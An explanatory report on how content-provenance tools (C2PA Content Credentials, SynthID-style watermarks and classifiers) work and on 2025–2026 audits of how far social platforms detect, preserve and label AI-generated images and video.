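# Why platforms fail to adopt available content provenance and detection tools

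## What are provenance and detection tools, and what would a platform do with them?

Content provenance is the history of a digital file, including who or what made it, with which tools, and what changed afterwards. People have long doctored photographs, but generators, the AI products that make images, video, audio or text on request, have made convincing fakes easy to make. A fake picture of a flood can look as good as a real one, and someone who sees it on Instagram has little except the picture to judge by. The platform, meaning the service that hosts and distributes other people's content, could tell that person where the picture came from if it had some way of knowing.

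There are roughly three kinds of tool for identifying AI-generated content. The provider (the company behind a generator) can attach a signed record to each file (Content Credentials). It can also embed a hidden signal in the content itself (a watermark). Where the provider has done neither, someone else can train a model to estimate from the content alone whether AI made it (a classifier). *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that public debate often calls all three "watermarking". However, the tools prove different things, and a platform that wants to use them depends on different companies for each.

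### Content Credentials

Content Credentials follow an open standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a body of technology and media companies. The record attached to a file, called a manifest, has three components (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about the file, such as that a certain program created it or that someone cropped it. The claim ties those statements to a signer, and the claim signature seals the manifest. The standard lists 20 ready-made assertions and requires two of them, a list of the actions performed on the file and a "hard binding" that ties the manifest to that file alone.

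The hard binding uses a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the file's bytes that becomes very different if any byte changes. A generator that supports the standard computes the hash, writes it into the manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate links the key to its owner and is of the same type that web browsers use to recognise a bank's website. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities whose certificates are accepted.

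To verify the file, software recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest, checks the signature, and traces the certificate to the trust list. If all three checks pass, the software can display the manifest's contents, including a field that marks any action an AI system performed.

A valid signature therefore proves that a trusted signer issued this record and that neither the record nor the file has changed since, but not that the record is true. According to C2PA's explainer for newcomers, verification shows that the information is well-formed, untampered and from a known signer, and readers must decide whether to believe that signer. For example, a camera that is working correctly could sign a photograph of a screen that displays a fake.

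A missing manifest doesn't prove much either. The same explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without Content Credentials. The scheme is voluntary, and *Content Credentials* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, advises against automatically trusting a file less because it has none. Its maker may have withheld the information for privacy, or had a camera that could not record it. The agencies also expect, though, that if most media carried credentials, the public would come to suspect the rest.

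The binding between a manifest and its picture is the weak point. According to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), it holds only while the file's bytes stay the same, and a platform that shrinks a photo to fit a phone changes nearly all of them. C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the manifest in an online repository and find it again through a "soft binding", which is either a watermark carrying an identifier or a fingerprint computed from the picture's features. A fingerprint requires no change to the picture, so it also works on old archives. But each lookup may match the wrong picture, which makes a recovered manifest less certain than one still bound to its file. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that a registry of millions of items needs a false-match rate of one in ten million per comparison, or lower.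 C2PA itself recommends that a person review any matches from a fingerprint search.

### Watermarks

SynthID, Google's family of invisible watermarks, is a convenient example because its makers have described both the image and the text versions in detail.

For images, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, use a pair of neural networks. An encoder *f* takes a finished image *x* and returns a nearly identical one; a decoder *g* examines an image and decides whether the mark is there. Training adjusts the two together to solve

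$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(f(x)),+1)+\ell(g(x),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon .$$

The first term penalises a missed mark and the second a false alarm, while the constraint keeps the visible difference *d* between the original and the marked image below a small limit ε. A fuller version of the problem adds random edits, such as compression and cropping, between the encoder and the decoder, so the mark has to survive ordinary handling. After training, the engineers run the decoder on unmarked images and choose a threshold that only a set share of them, say one in a thousand, will exceed. That share is the false-positive rate. At about that rate, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners recognised 99.98% of marked images across 30 common transformations of 10,000 images. Google ran these tests itself, and they cover everyday edits. Gowal and colleagues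 promise only to make a determined attack difficult and expensive.

Text offers no pixels to nudge. A reader sees every character, so the provider hides the signal in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability and then, in effect, draws lots. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, replace the lottery with a small knockout tournament:

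1. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a seed.
2. The seed drives several scoring functions, each of which gives every candidate token a 0 or a 1 that looks random to anyone without the key.
3. With three functions, the model draws eight candidates from its usual probabilities and pairs them off. The higher score under the first function wins each pair, and chance breaks the ties.
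4. The survivors meet under the second function and then the third. The last one standing becomes the next token.

Averaged over many seeds, each token appears as often as it would have without the tournament, so readers notice nothing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a version of this method. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares it to a Monopoly game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of from dice. The moves look random, but someone who knows pi can check a list of them against its digits afterwards.

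Detection is that check. Whoever holds the key recomputes the scores for a text of *T* tokens under *m* functions and takes the average:

$$\text{Score}(x)=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t,r_t).$$

Here *r* is the seed at each position. Text written without the key should score about one half on average, and watermarked text should score higher. The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high as the passage being tested by chance. With a single scoring function, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should collect about 100 ones, and roughly 3 in 1,000 such passages would collect 120 or more. Detection depends mostly on length, because the chance of unmarked text reaching the same 60% share of ones falls to about one in a hundred million at 800 tokens.

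A detector that flags only texts with a p-value below 0.001 will, if the statistics hold, flag one unmarked text in a thousand. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, regard this guarantee as the great advantage of a watermark over guesswork. The probability that a flagged text is AI-made also depends on how many of the tested texts carry a watermark, so a p-value of 0.001 does not mean that the text is 99.9% likely to be AI-made.

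The other factor is entropy, a measure of how much real choice the model had. In *TextSeal* (2026), a related scheme, unmarked text of *T* tokens scores *T* on average, and marked text scores at least *T* + 0.64*H*, where *H* is the entropy of the passage. When the model has no choice, the watermark leaves no signal. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work and has reached "Principia", where only one word can follow. Computer code has many such places. A picture has many pixels that can each shift slightly without anyone noticing, which is why Susser and colleagues class images, audio and video as easy to mark and text as hard.

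A text watermark is also only evidence that a model chose some of the words, which doesn't establish authorship. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that proofreading alone may trigger the watermark too, although Anthropic adds that a few corrections will often not be enough to register.

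All of this requires the watermark key. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, did not have it and used only prompts and responses to test whether Claude's text is watermarked. A published test found no watermark in ten configurations on a model that Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test found a shift in word choice, but the model refused 44% of the requests, at uneven rates across the conditions, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. After Anthropic listed two older models as marked, one of them showed a shift of the same size. That is suggestive, but hardly enough evidence for a platform to label posts. A platform needs the key, or a service run by someone who has it, and providers differ in what they allow. OpenAI runs a public checker for its own images, audio and PDF files, whereas Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes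 a text detector restricted to a group that others can apply to join.

### Classifiers

A classifier can detect AI-made content without a planted signal. Its developer trains a model on a large set of examples labeled as human-made or AI-made until its scores separate the two groups. The classifier then scores each new item, and the operator chooses the score above which items are flagged as AI-made. A lower threshold catches more AI content but also wrongly flags more human-made work.

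Watermark detectors have a threshold as well. The designers of a text watermark can calculate how likely unmarked text is to match the pattern by chance, because they built the pattern. For SynthID's image version, they measure the false-positive rate on unmarked pictures. The operator of a classifier also has to measure this rate, using samples of human work. But a classifier looks for traits that human work may share, and the measured rate holds only for work that resembles the samples. Dathathri and colleagues note that text classifiers do badly on unfamiliar kinds of writing and may wrongly flag some groups, such as non-native speakers, more often. Classifiers also need retraining as developers build generators that imitate human work more closely, which leaves fewer differences to detect.

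A platform can run a classifier on any content without depending on a provider for a key, even on unmarked output from a model that somebody downloaded and runs at home. But the platform learns less from the result. Gowal and colleagues stress that detecting AI content is not the same as establishing its provenance, because even a correct "AI-made" verdict usually leaves open which generator made it.

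| Tool | What a positive result proves | What its absence proves | Who must cooperate | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | A known signer issued this record, and the file has not changed since | Almost nothing; most files never had any | The provider signs, and every service on the way preserves the record | The record drops off or stops matching when the file changes |
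| Watermark | Very probably, a particular provider's tool helped make the content | No detectable mark from that provider; other AI remains possible | The provider plants the mark, and the key holder gives access to detection | Too little signal, above all in short, factual or heavily rewritten text |
| Classifier | Nothing firm; the content resembles known AI output | Nothing firm; the content resembles known human work | Nobody outside the platform, if it has its own model | Mistakes on unfamiliar content and new generators |

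### One photo, four steps

The industry settled on a common standard fairly early. C2PA began in 2021, uniting the Content Authenticity Initiative, led by Adobe, and Project Origin, led by Microsoft and the BBC. By January 2025, according to the NSA and its partners, its steering committee included OpenAI as well as Google and Meta, the owners of YouTube and Instagram. In 2024, OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to its images and, according to Gowal and colleagues, Meta announced that it would follow the C2PA specifications and show the information to users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Four things have to go right for a platform to keep a promise like Meta's. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a photo of a flooded high street and posts it on Instagram.

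OpenAI controls whether provenance information is embedded in the images ChatGPT generates. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), these images now get both a signed C2PA manifest and a SynthID watermark, because the manifest holds more detail and the watermark is more likely to last. European law now pushes providers to embed this kind of information, but someone who runs an open model on a home computer can skip this step.

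A manifest can be lost before the platform receives anything, because the person posting may upload a screenshot, which is a new file with no manifest. People take screenshots without meaning to hide anything. After upload, the platform typically makes smaller, compressed copies for different screens. These copies no longer match the hash in the manifest, even if they look identical to the original. The standard lets the platform sign a new manifest that lists the resizing and names the original as its parent. If the platform doesn't do this, the manifest is lost or useless, and the watermark is probably all that remains.

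To read the photo's manifest, Instagram needs only the trust list and software that follows the open standard. To read the watermark, it needs a detector from Google or from OpenAI, whose verification service recognises only OpenAI's own output. It can run a classifier on its own. A platform can read the manifest at upload, before it makes any copies, and store the result. It could then show its own users a label even though the copies carry no manifest. If someone downloads the photo and posts it elsewhere, the next platform will receive a file with no manifest.

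The platform alone decides what to show users. It can put an AI label on the photo, place the information in a menu, or show nothing. A label is platform-applied when it is based on a signal, and creator-applied when the person posting declares the use of AI. Labels are hard to word because the same signal can accompany a fabricated image of a flood and a real photo that someone retouched with an AI tool. The platform could also use the information in ways its users don't see. C2PA suggests checking that a news video comes from the outlet that posted it. Susser and colleagues would rather use watermarks to measure how much AI content is circulating overall, much as epidemiologists test wastewater instead of individual patients.

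If the flood photo appears in the feed with no label, a user cannot tell which step failed. The generator may not have marked it, or the upload may have removed the mark. Instagram may not have checked for a mark, or may have checked and chosen not to label the photo. A genuine photo of a flood would also appear without a label, so the user cannot tell the two apart.

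## How far have platforms adopted these tools?

Someone who scrolls past the flood photo can't tell which step failed, but an auditor can find out by generating a picture, checking which signals the file carries, posting it and looking for a label. If the platform offers a download, the auditor can also check which signals survived the upload. In a controlled upload like this, the auditor knows that AI made the content. However, the files come straight from the generator, so they are in better condition than much of what people share.

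Other auditors collect posts from the platform and judge by eye which ones are AI-made. These field samples include content that has passed through editing apps, screenshots and other platforms. But the auditors will miss the most convincing fakes and may disagree about the rest. Researchers and journalists have done both kinds of audit since 2025, and have reported labelling rates from about 1% to more than 80%.

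### What platforms and generators offered in 2025

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the public policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Twenty-seven had some rule about AI content, most often a reminder that existing bans on things like impersonation also cover AI. Only 18 had a policy on disclosing or labelling AI content, and 13 said they applied labels automatically. Nine described reading embedded signals such as Content Credentials, and five described using classifiers.

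The nine included Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, so the biggest platforms were far ahead of the rest, according to the companies' own descriptions. Gao and colleagues caution that platforms' practices can differ from their claims. Some of the descriptions were only of plans; Vimeo, for example, called reliable automatic labelling a long-term goal.

Platforms can only read signals that generators embed. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) made at least two images with each of 50 widely used image generators and checked the files for metadata and watermarks. Nineteen generators (38%) left some machine-readable mark, but five of them did so only in some images. Twelve generators used metadata, the most common method, but only five of those followed the C2PA standard. Nine generators added a visible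 mark, which five of them let users remove by ticking a box or paying for a subscription.

Marking was much more common among companies that both build their own model and run the service. Eight of ten such companies did it, compared with two of the ten open models and apps the researchers tried on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An app built on another company's model does not automatically inherit that model's watermark. The 38% figure may be too low, because the researchers could find an invisible watermark only if its maker had published a detector.

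Marking appeared much more common by September 2026. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) generated 17 images and videos with ten popular tools, and 15 of the files (88%) carried a machine-readable signal. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's 38%, because the ten tools came mostly from large companies that run their own models, and that group was already at 80% in the earlier study. Marking by small apps and open models may have changed much less.

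### The audits of 2025

Early in 2024, before Meta began labelling, DiResta and Goldstein found no platform-applied labels on 120 popular Facebook pages with a lot of AI content, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues. By mid-2025 labels had appeared, but creators had applied most of them.

For *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, Kuipers (2025) collected more than 12,000 TikTok videos and YouTube Shorts with hashtags such as #aiart. These should have been easy to label because the people posting them had already disclosed their use of AI, but only about 38% of the TikTok videos and 52% of the YouTube ones had a label. In a smaller sample that Kuipers checked by hand against each platform's rules, TikTok videos often lacked a required label, while YouTube videos often had one they didn't need. She found very few labels that TikTok seemed to have applied. YouTube did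 not show who had applied a label, and usually put it in the expanded description, where few viewers would look.

For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags that weren't about AI. Its researchers ran the searches in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025 and annotated the top results by hand. Roughly a quarter of the posts contained AI content. About half of the AI content on TikTok was labelled, compared with less than a quarter on Instagram, even though the researchers counted an AI hashtag in the caption as a label.

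A second AI Forensics investigation, *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, followed 354 TikTok accounts that automatically make and post AI content. In a month, these accounts published more than 43,000 posts, which drew 4.5 billion views. TikTok labelled less than 1.38% of the content, and 55% had no disclosure from anyone. These accounts are close to a worst case, since their owners have every reason to avoid a label that might reduce their views. However, they also post so much that a platform should find them hard to overlook.

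In October 2025, two news organisations ran upload tests. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora app, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the Content Credentials. Only YouTube added a disclosure, a notice in the video's description that read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

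One video is a very small test, and this one went beyond what some of the companies had promised. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, so the missing labels on their platforms were gaps in coverage more than broken promises. The removal of the credentials is stronger evidence than the missing labels because it happened on every platform, including those of Google, Meta and Microsoft, which sit on C2PA's steering committee.

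Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own in-app tool and no others.

Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Each company controlled every step from the generator to the label, so these failures are hard to blame on other companies. Representatives of Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said that labelling was a work in progress.

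### March 2026

Indicator repeated the exercise the following March with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 items, or 14%, and was the only one of the five platforms that had not improved since October.

The 67% reflects that LinkedIn and Pinterest each failed on one of the three generators. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, a summary from IPTC, the standards body for news media, reports that LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised files from OpenAI and Meta but missed Google's. These failures occurred because the generators recorded the AI origin in different metadata formats.

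A LinkedIn user's chance of seeing a label on an AI picture therefore depended on which tool made the picture, rather than being two in three for every picture. The chance was close to 100% if the picture came from ChatGPT and close to zero if it came from Meta AI. If Indicator had left Meta out of the test, LinkedIn would have scored about 100%. Indicator also found that the result depended on the device used for the upload, even though the device has no bearing on the picture's origin.

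### The September 2026 audit

Rijsbosch and colleagues combined both methods on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. For the upload test, they asked ten generators for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some generators made only one or the other, so there were 17 files. On 21 September 2026, they posted the files from an empty account with standard settings, and they checked for automatic labels 24 hours later. YouTube Shorts accepts only video, so there were 59 uploads.

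The platforms labelled 36 of the 59, or 61%. The last column of the table shows the share of AI labels that users could see without opening the description, based on posts the team collected separately.

| Platform | Uploads labelled | Files missed although they carried a signal | Labels visible directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | Kling image and video | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | OpenAI image and video; Adobe, Kling and Runway images | 100% |
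| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | All files from Adobe, CapCut, HappyHorse, Kling and Meta | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | Grok, Kling and OpenAI videos | 82% |

Missing machine-readable marks explain little of this. Only the two files from Luma, a video and image generator, lacked one. Excluding Luma's seven uploads, the platforms still labelled only 34 of 52, or 65%. TikTok states that it reads C2PA metadata, yet it failed to label both OpenAI files, although the researchers had verified their Content Credentials before uploading. YouTube labelled Luma's video, which carried only a visible watermark, so it presumably has some other way to detect AI content, perhaps the internal detection system it introduced in May.

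Each platform labelled every file from its own company's generator (Meta AI on Instagram, CapCut on TikTok, Grok on X and Gemini on YouTube), for a total of six out of six. They labelled 30 of the 53 files from other generators, or 57%. Google and Meta seem to have largely fixed their 2025 failure to recognise their own output, and most of the remaining failures involve content from outside the company. However, the test was small, covering one account, one day and one kind of scene.

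The team then downloaded the posts where it could and repeated the checks. Most of the original signals were gone. Those that remained were mainly the ones that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools can read, presumably the watermarks. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, both as ordinary metadata and as Content Credentials. Some YouTube downloads also had C2PA data.

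For the field sample, the researchers searched the four platforms at the end of August 2026 with 20 keywords. Fifteen related to risks that large platforms must manage under EU law, such as "war", "explosion" and "migrants", and five were about AI, such as "deepfake". The searches returned 10,722 posts with an image or video. Three of the researchers annotated 500 randomly chosen posts, using a definition of deepfake drawn from the European Commission's guidelines. Roughly, a deepfake is generated or manipulated content that resembles people, places or events that exist or plausibly could, and that a viewer would mistake for authentic.

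They judged 177 of the 500 posts to be wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and 75 to be deepfakes. Of these, 43 came from the risk keywords, and only 14 of those (33%) had a platform's AI label. The deepfakes, which included fabricated war footage and many depictions of politicians, had a median of 160,000 views.

Even if the 43 posts were a random sample of such deepfakes, the true labelling rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 20% to 48%. The annotators also agreed only moderately on some of the criteria before they discussed their differences. They counted a post as generated only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed some of the best fakes. In five cases, a platform had labelled a post in which the researchers had found no clear sign of AI.

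Labelling rates were much higher for posts found through the AI keywords. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that people who write "deepfake" in a caption are also more willing to label the post, or less inclined to strip the signals from it. This may help explain why the platforms did much better on the test uploads, which nobody had tampered with, than on the risky deepfakes. Better metadata reading would not help platforms label a fabricated video of an explosion if the video had lost its metadata while passing through other apps, or came from an open model that never marked it.

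Across the whole set of posts, 34% of those on Instagram had an AI label, compared with 21% on TikTok, 12% on YouTube and 5% on X. These figures don't measure how diligently each platform labels AI content, because nobody knows how much of each platform's content was AI-made. X may have labelled a smaller share because it missed more AI posts, or because the searches found fewer of them there.

Disclosure may be worse in advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reported on Resemble AI's study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble AI sells detection tools, so it benefits from an alarming result, and its own classifier decided which ads contained AI media, so the classifier's errors affect the count. But with only two disclosures among 3,379 flagged files, a large gap would remain even if the false-positive rate were high.

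### Why the rates do not form a trend

The headline numbers measure different things, so they can't be read as a trend. The October 2025 figures are one platform in eight and 33% of posts. The figures from the September 2026 audit are 61% and, for deepfakes in risky contexts, 33%.

Auditors define a label differently. AI Forensics counted hashtags in captions, which Rijsbosch and colleagues left out because users often don't see them while scrolling. The Washington Post gave YouTube credit for a notice in the description. Upload tests look for labels that the platform itself applies, while field samples usually include creators' labels too. The content that auditors think should have a label also varies, from anything AI-made to deepfakes alone. X appears in the September audit but in neither of Indicator's, and LinkedIn and Pinterest, the best performers in March, are missing from the September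 one. A platform's score can also depend mostly on which generators the auditor picked, as with LinkedIn's 67%.

Platforms' own reports are not enough to establish how far they have adopted these tools. EU law requires platforms to log their moderation decisions in a public database, but the database has no filter for labelling. Only Instagram's entries allowed a meaningful breakdown for synthetic media, and nearly all of those entries concerned posts that Instagram had removed or demoted.

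A few narrower comparisons are more trustworthy. Indicator tested the same five platforms twice with the same basic method, and four of them improved within five months. The September test can also be narrowed to files made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the three companies in Indicator's March audit. Instagram labelled all five of those files, after labelling 14% in March. Five files is a very small sample, and files from one generator tend to pass or fail together, but a change that large is unlikely to be luck. IPTC had concluded in March that Instagram was not examining C2PA data at all, but by September Instagram was evidently recognising files from Google and OpenAI by some means.

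In October 2025, TikTok labelled nothing made outside its own app. A year later, it labelled files from Adobe, Google, Kling, Meta and others. YouTube was less consistent. It recognised every OpenAI file in March but missed the only one it received in September.

The source of the labels has changed as well. On the automated TikTok accounts of 2025, creators' labels outnumbered TikTok's by about 30 to 1. In the 2026 field sample, creators had applied 37% of the AI labels on TikTok and 42% on Instagram, so the platforms had applied most of the rest. The two samples are too different to give a precise rate of change, but the shift is large. It matters for adoption because a creator's label requires no provenance technology.

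### Not reading, not showing and not keeping

When a platform shows no label on a test post that carries a signal, there are at least two possible reasons.

The platform may not check for the signal at all. This is probably true of many of the 13 platforms that had published no rules specific to AI content when Gao and colleagues looked. Snapchat, which The Washington Post contacted, did not appear to have any ties to Content Credentials. X left C2PA after Elon Musk bought the platform. A UK parliamentary briefing from January 2026, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, reported no specific AI labelling on X beyond Community Notes, which are corrections written by users. Eight months later, X was labelling files from Google, OpenAI and Runway.

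A platform may also read the signal without showing users the result. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity and helped create C2PA, told Indicator in October 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes used it only internally. If he is right, some of the failures in the audits happened because platforms could read the data but chose not to display it, though outsiders can't tell how many.

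Some platforms label AI content where few people will see the label. In August 2026, 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. TikTok and X put all of theirs in plain view. Instagram had the highest detection rate of the four platforms and X had the lowest, so a single adoption score would hide the difference between detecting AI content and labeling it visibly.

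A platform can label a post correctly and still fail to preserve its provenance signal. Preservation has improved least. All eight platforms failed at it in October 2025, and of the four in the September audit, only TikTok consistently attached a replacement signal. Even if a watermark survives the download, the next platform may be unable to read it. In August 2026, Indicator could find detectors for only six of 13 companies.

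### How much of the failure remains

The largest platforms now make some use of these tools. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all label AI content automatically, and each recognises content made by its own company's generators. They still fall short in handling content that moves from one company to another, preserving signals after upload, and labelling the deepfakes that mislead people most, about two-thirds of which went unlabelled. For smaller platforms, there is little evidence beyond what they published about themselves in 2025, which was not encouraging.

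YouTube and X have announced more AI labels since the September audit. YouTube began labelling AI-generated music in October, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *YouTube labels AI-generated music*. In November, X's head of brand safety presented labels that would tell users how AI contributed to a post and why the system had flagged it. According to Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026), X was still testing them and hoped that creators' disputes over labels would help it improve its detection.

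Meta went further on 2 December. Instagram will stop recommending realistic AI images and videos that their creators have not labelled (Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026). In August, its labelling rule for creators covered video and audio but not images. Facebook also adopted a similar policy on 2 December. It will notify creators that it has limited a post's reach, and they can then add a label or ask for a review (Hutchinson, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, 2026). Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose will face restrictions on their whole profile or page.

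No audit has yet tested these policies. They make creators responsible for labeling AI content, but Meta can demote a post for undisclosed AI content only after detecting that content. Meta will therefore have the information needed to label every post it demotes under the new rules.

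## What does it cost a platform to read, keep and show provenance data?

Before C2PA existed, platforms were already discarding most of the data inside uploaded files, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI.

### What happens to a photo on upload

People on a platform rarely see the file that someone uploaded. The platform's servers convert it to a standard format, make a thumbnail and several display sizes, and delete much of the metadata. A content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers around the world that keep copies of files close to viewers, may then convert the picture again. *How to keep C2PA Content Credentials*, a developer's blog post (seunghyeonlab, 2026), lists each of these stages as a place where a manifest can be lost. The upload still succeeds and no error appears in the logs, so engineers may never notice the loss unless they test for it.

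Platforms shrink photos because a photo straight from a phone is much larger than a feed needs, and smaller copies take less storage and load faster. Deleting metadata saves a little more space and protects users' privacy. Comparitech, a consumer privacy and security site, explains that a photo's metadata can include where it was taken. Someone who posts a photo of a sofa they want to sell could unknowingly reveal their home address.

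*Durable Content Credentials*, a blog post by the software vendor SoftwareSeni, describes the loss of manifests as a side effect of this routine. The manifest is stored in the file next to the camera data, and the same automatic step deletes both. That would explain why all eight platforms in The Washington Post's test lost the credentials, including those whose owners help run C2PA.

That doesn't explain why platforms still lose metadata, because image software can keep some of it and delete the rest. *Strip image metadata*, from the web hosting service WordPress VIP, describes one setting that removes inessential camera data but keeps the colour information. Another deletes everything, but first applies the orientation data so that the picture doesn't end up sideways. *Preserve Content Credentials*, from Cloudflare, which runs a large CDN, describes an option to keep C2PA data when Cloudflare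 transforms an image. A platform with its own image software would have to build the equivalent, but engineers elsewhere have already solved the problem.

### The work that adoption adds

Free software can do much of the work of reading a manifest, but the standard keeps changing. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes version 2.4, which supports many media types and file formats. Generators don't all adopt a new version at once.

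The checks are quick. A web browser verifies signatures whenever it opens a secure page, and hashing a video takes far less computing than compressing it. Keeping the trust list up to date takes more work. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker who strips the manifest from an AI image and signs the image as a camera photo with a stolen certificate. The new signature is valid, so a platform will catch the fake only if somebody has reported the theft and the platform's copy of the trust list is current.

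A platform also has to decide what to do when its tools disagree. Young and colleagues listed 60 possible combinations of results from checking a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence about the file's origin. In those cases, either the file had a valid manifest, or its watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. They advise companies to consider showing the public only high-confidence results. This also reduces the work, because a platform that finds a valid manifest can skip the other two checks.

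Keeping credentials takes more work than reading them, because each resized copy needs a new manifest with its own hash and signature. C2PA's guidance for implementers says that creating a manifest "is not a lightweight operation", since the software has to sign it and may have to fetch credentials from online services. It recommends creating manifests as rarely as possible. The platform also needs its own signing certificate, according to *Preserving C2PA Manifests Across the Media Production Workflow*, a guide from SSL.com, which sells certificates.

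A platform that received 100 million photos a day and made five copies of each would need about 5,800 signatures a second to sign every copy. A few ordinary servers could do the cryptography, though protecting the key and contacting outside services would add to the cost. The platform could instead create a manifest only when someone downloads a file, since most people see the pictures only inside the app, where a label can tell them what they need to know. TikTok already attaches a manifest to its downloads.

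A platform might need only one extra field in a post's database entry to store the result of a check. Storage becomes expensive if the platform also wants to recover missing manifests by matching fingerprints. A fingerprint of one image is small, but a video may need one for every frame, and human reviewers need thumbnails to compare. Young and colleagues describe this trade-off but give no prices.

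Licence terms can rule out the most accurate models, and hardware differences can make detectors inconsistent. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark, fingerprinting models trained on data restricted to non-commercial use detected up to 75.5% of altered images, while the best model with a permissive licence detected 65.0% at the same false-match rate. They also found that a watermark detector could read different bits from the same picture on two common types of processor, because the processors converted colours differently. An engineer would have to find and fix this problem before a platform could rely on the detector across servers with different processors.

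The label then has to work on the website and in every app. Indicator found that labelling depended on the upload device, which suggests that some platforms had not managed this by March 2026. Platforms also have no agreed design to copy. Young and colleagues found that platforms display provenance in very different ways, and want C2PA to develop design standards based on research into what users understand.

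Reading, keeping and showing provenance data is mostly engineering that a platform does once and then maintains, but labels that require human judgement take staff time on every post. Meta has three labels for manipulated media, according to *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Software applies the ordinary "AI Info" label, but only Meta's in-house policy staff can apply the two "High Risk" labels, which are for media likely to deceive the public about something important.

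The ruling concerned a fake video of destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa, which drew more than 700,000 views on Facebook in June 2025. Six users reported it, and Meta's software sent it to outside fact-checkers the same day, but the fact-checkers never reviewed it. The Oversight Board says this was not unusual, because Meta flags more posts than fact-checkers can handle. Meta's policy staff examined the video only after the Board took up the case, and decided it was too late for a label to matter. The Board ruled the video should have had a "High Risk AI" label.

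No major platform seems to have published what it spends on reading, keeping or showing provenance data. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimated the cloud cost of embedding watermarks, but the companies that run generators would pay most of that. The best available way to test whether cost explains platforms' failure to adopt these tools is therefore to look at what platforms have chosen to do.

### The same tag in two places

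IPTC maintains a vocabulary called Digital Source Type, which describes how an image was made. It has separate terms for a photo from a digital camera and the output of a generative model. In March 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI used it to mark their AI images.

Google and OpenAI wrote the term inside a signed C2PA manifest, while Meta AI wrote it in the file's ordinary photo metadata, which has no signature. According to IPTC, LinkedIn read the manifest but not the ordinary metadata, and Instagram seemed to read the ordinary metadata but not the manifest. TikTok and YouTube, like LinkedIn, missed Meta's tag. Pinterest checked both places, but its software couldn't interpret Google's manifest, which was more complex than OpenAI's and followed a different version of the standard.

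IPTC recommends that every generator write the term in both places, but platforms could also solve the problem by reading both. The ordinary metadata is easier to read because the software only has to look up a text field, without computing a hash or tracing a certificate. LinkedIn had built the harder check but not the easier one, so expense probably doesn't explain the omission.

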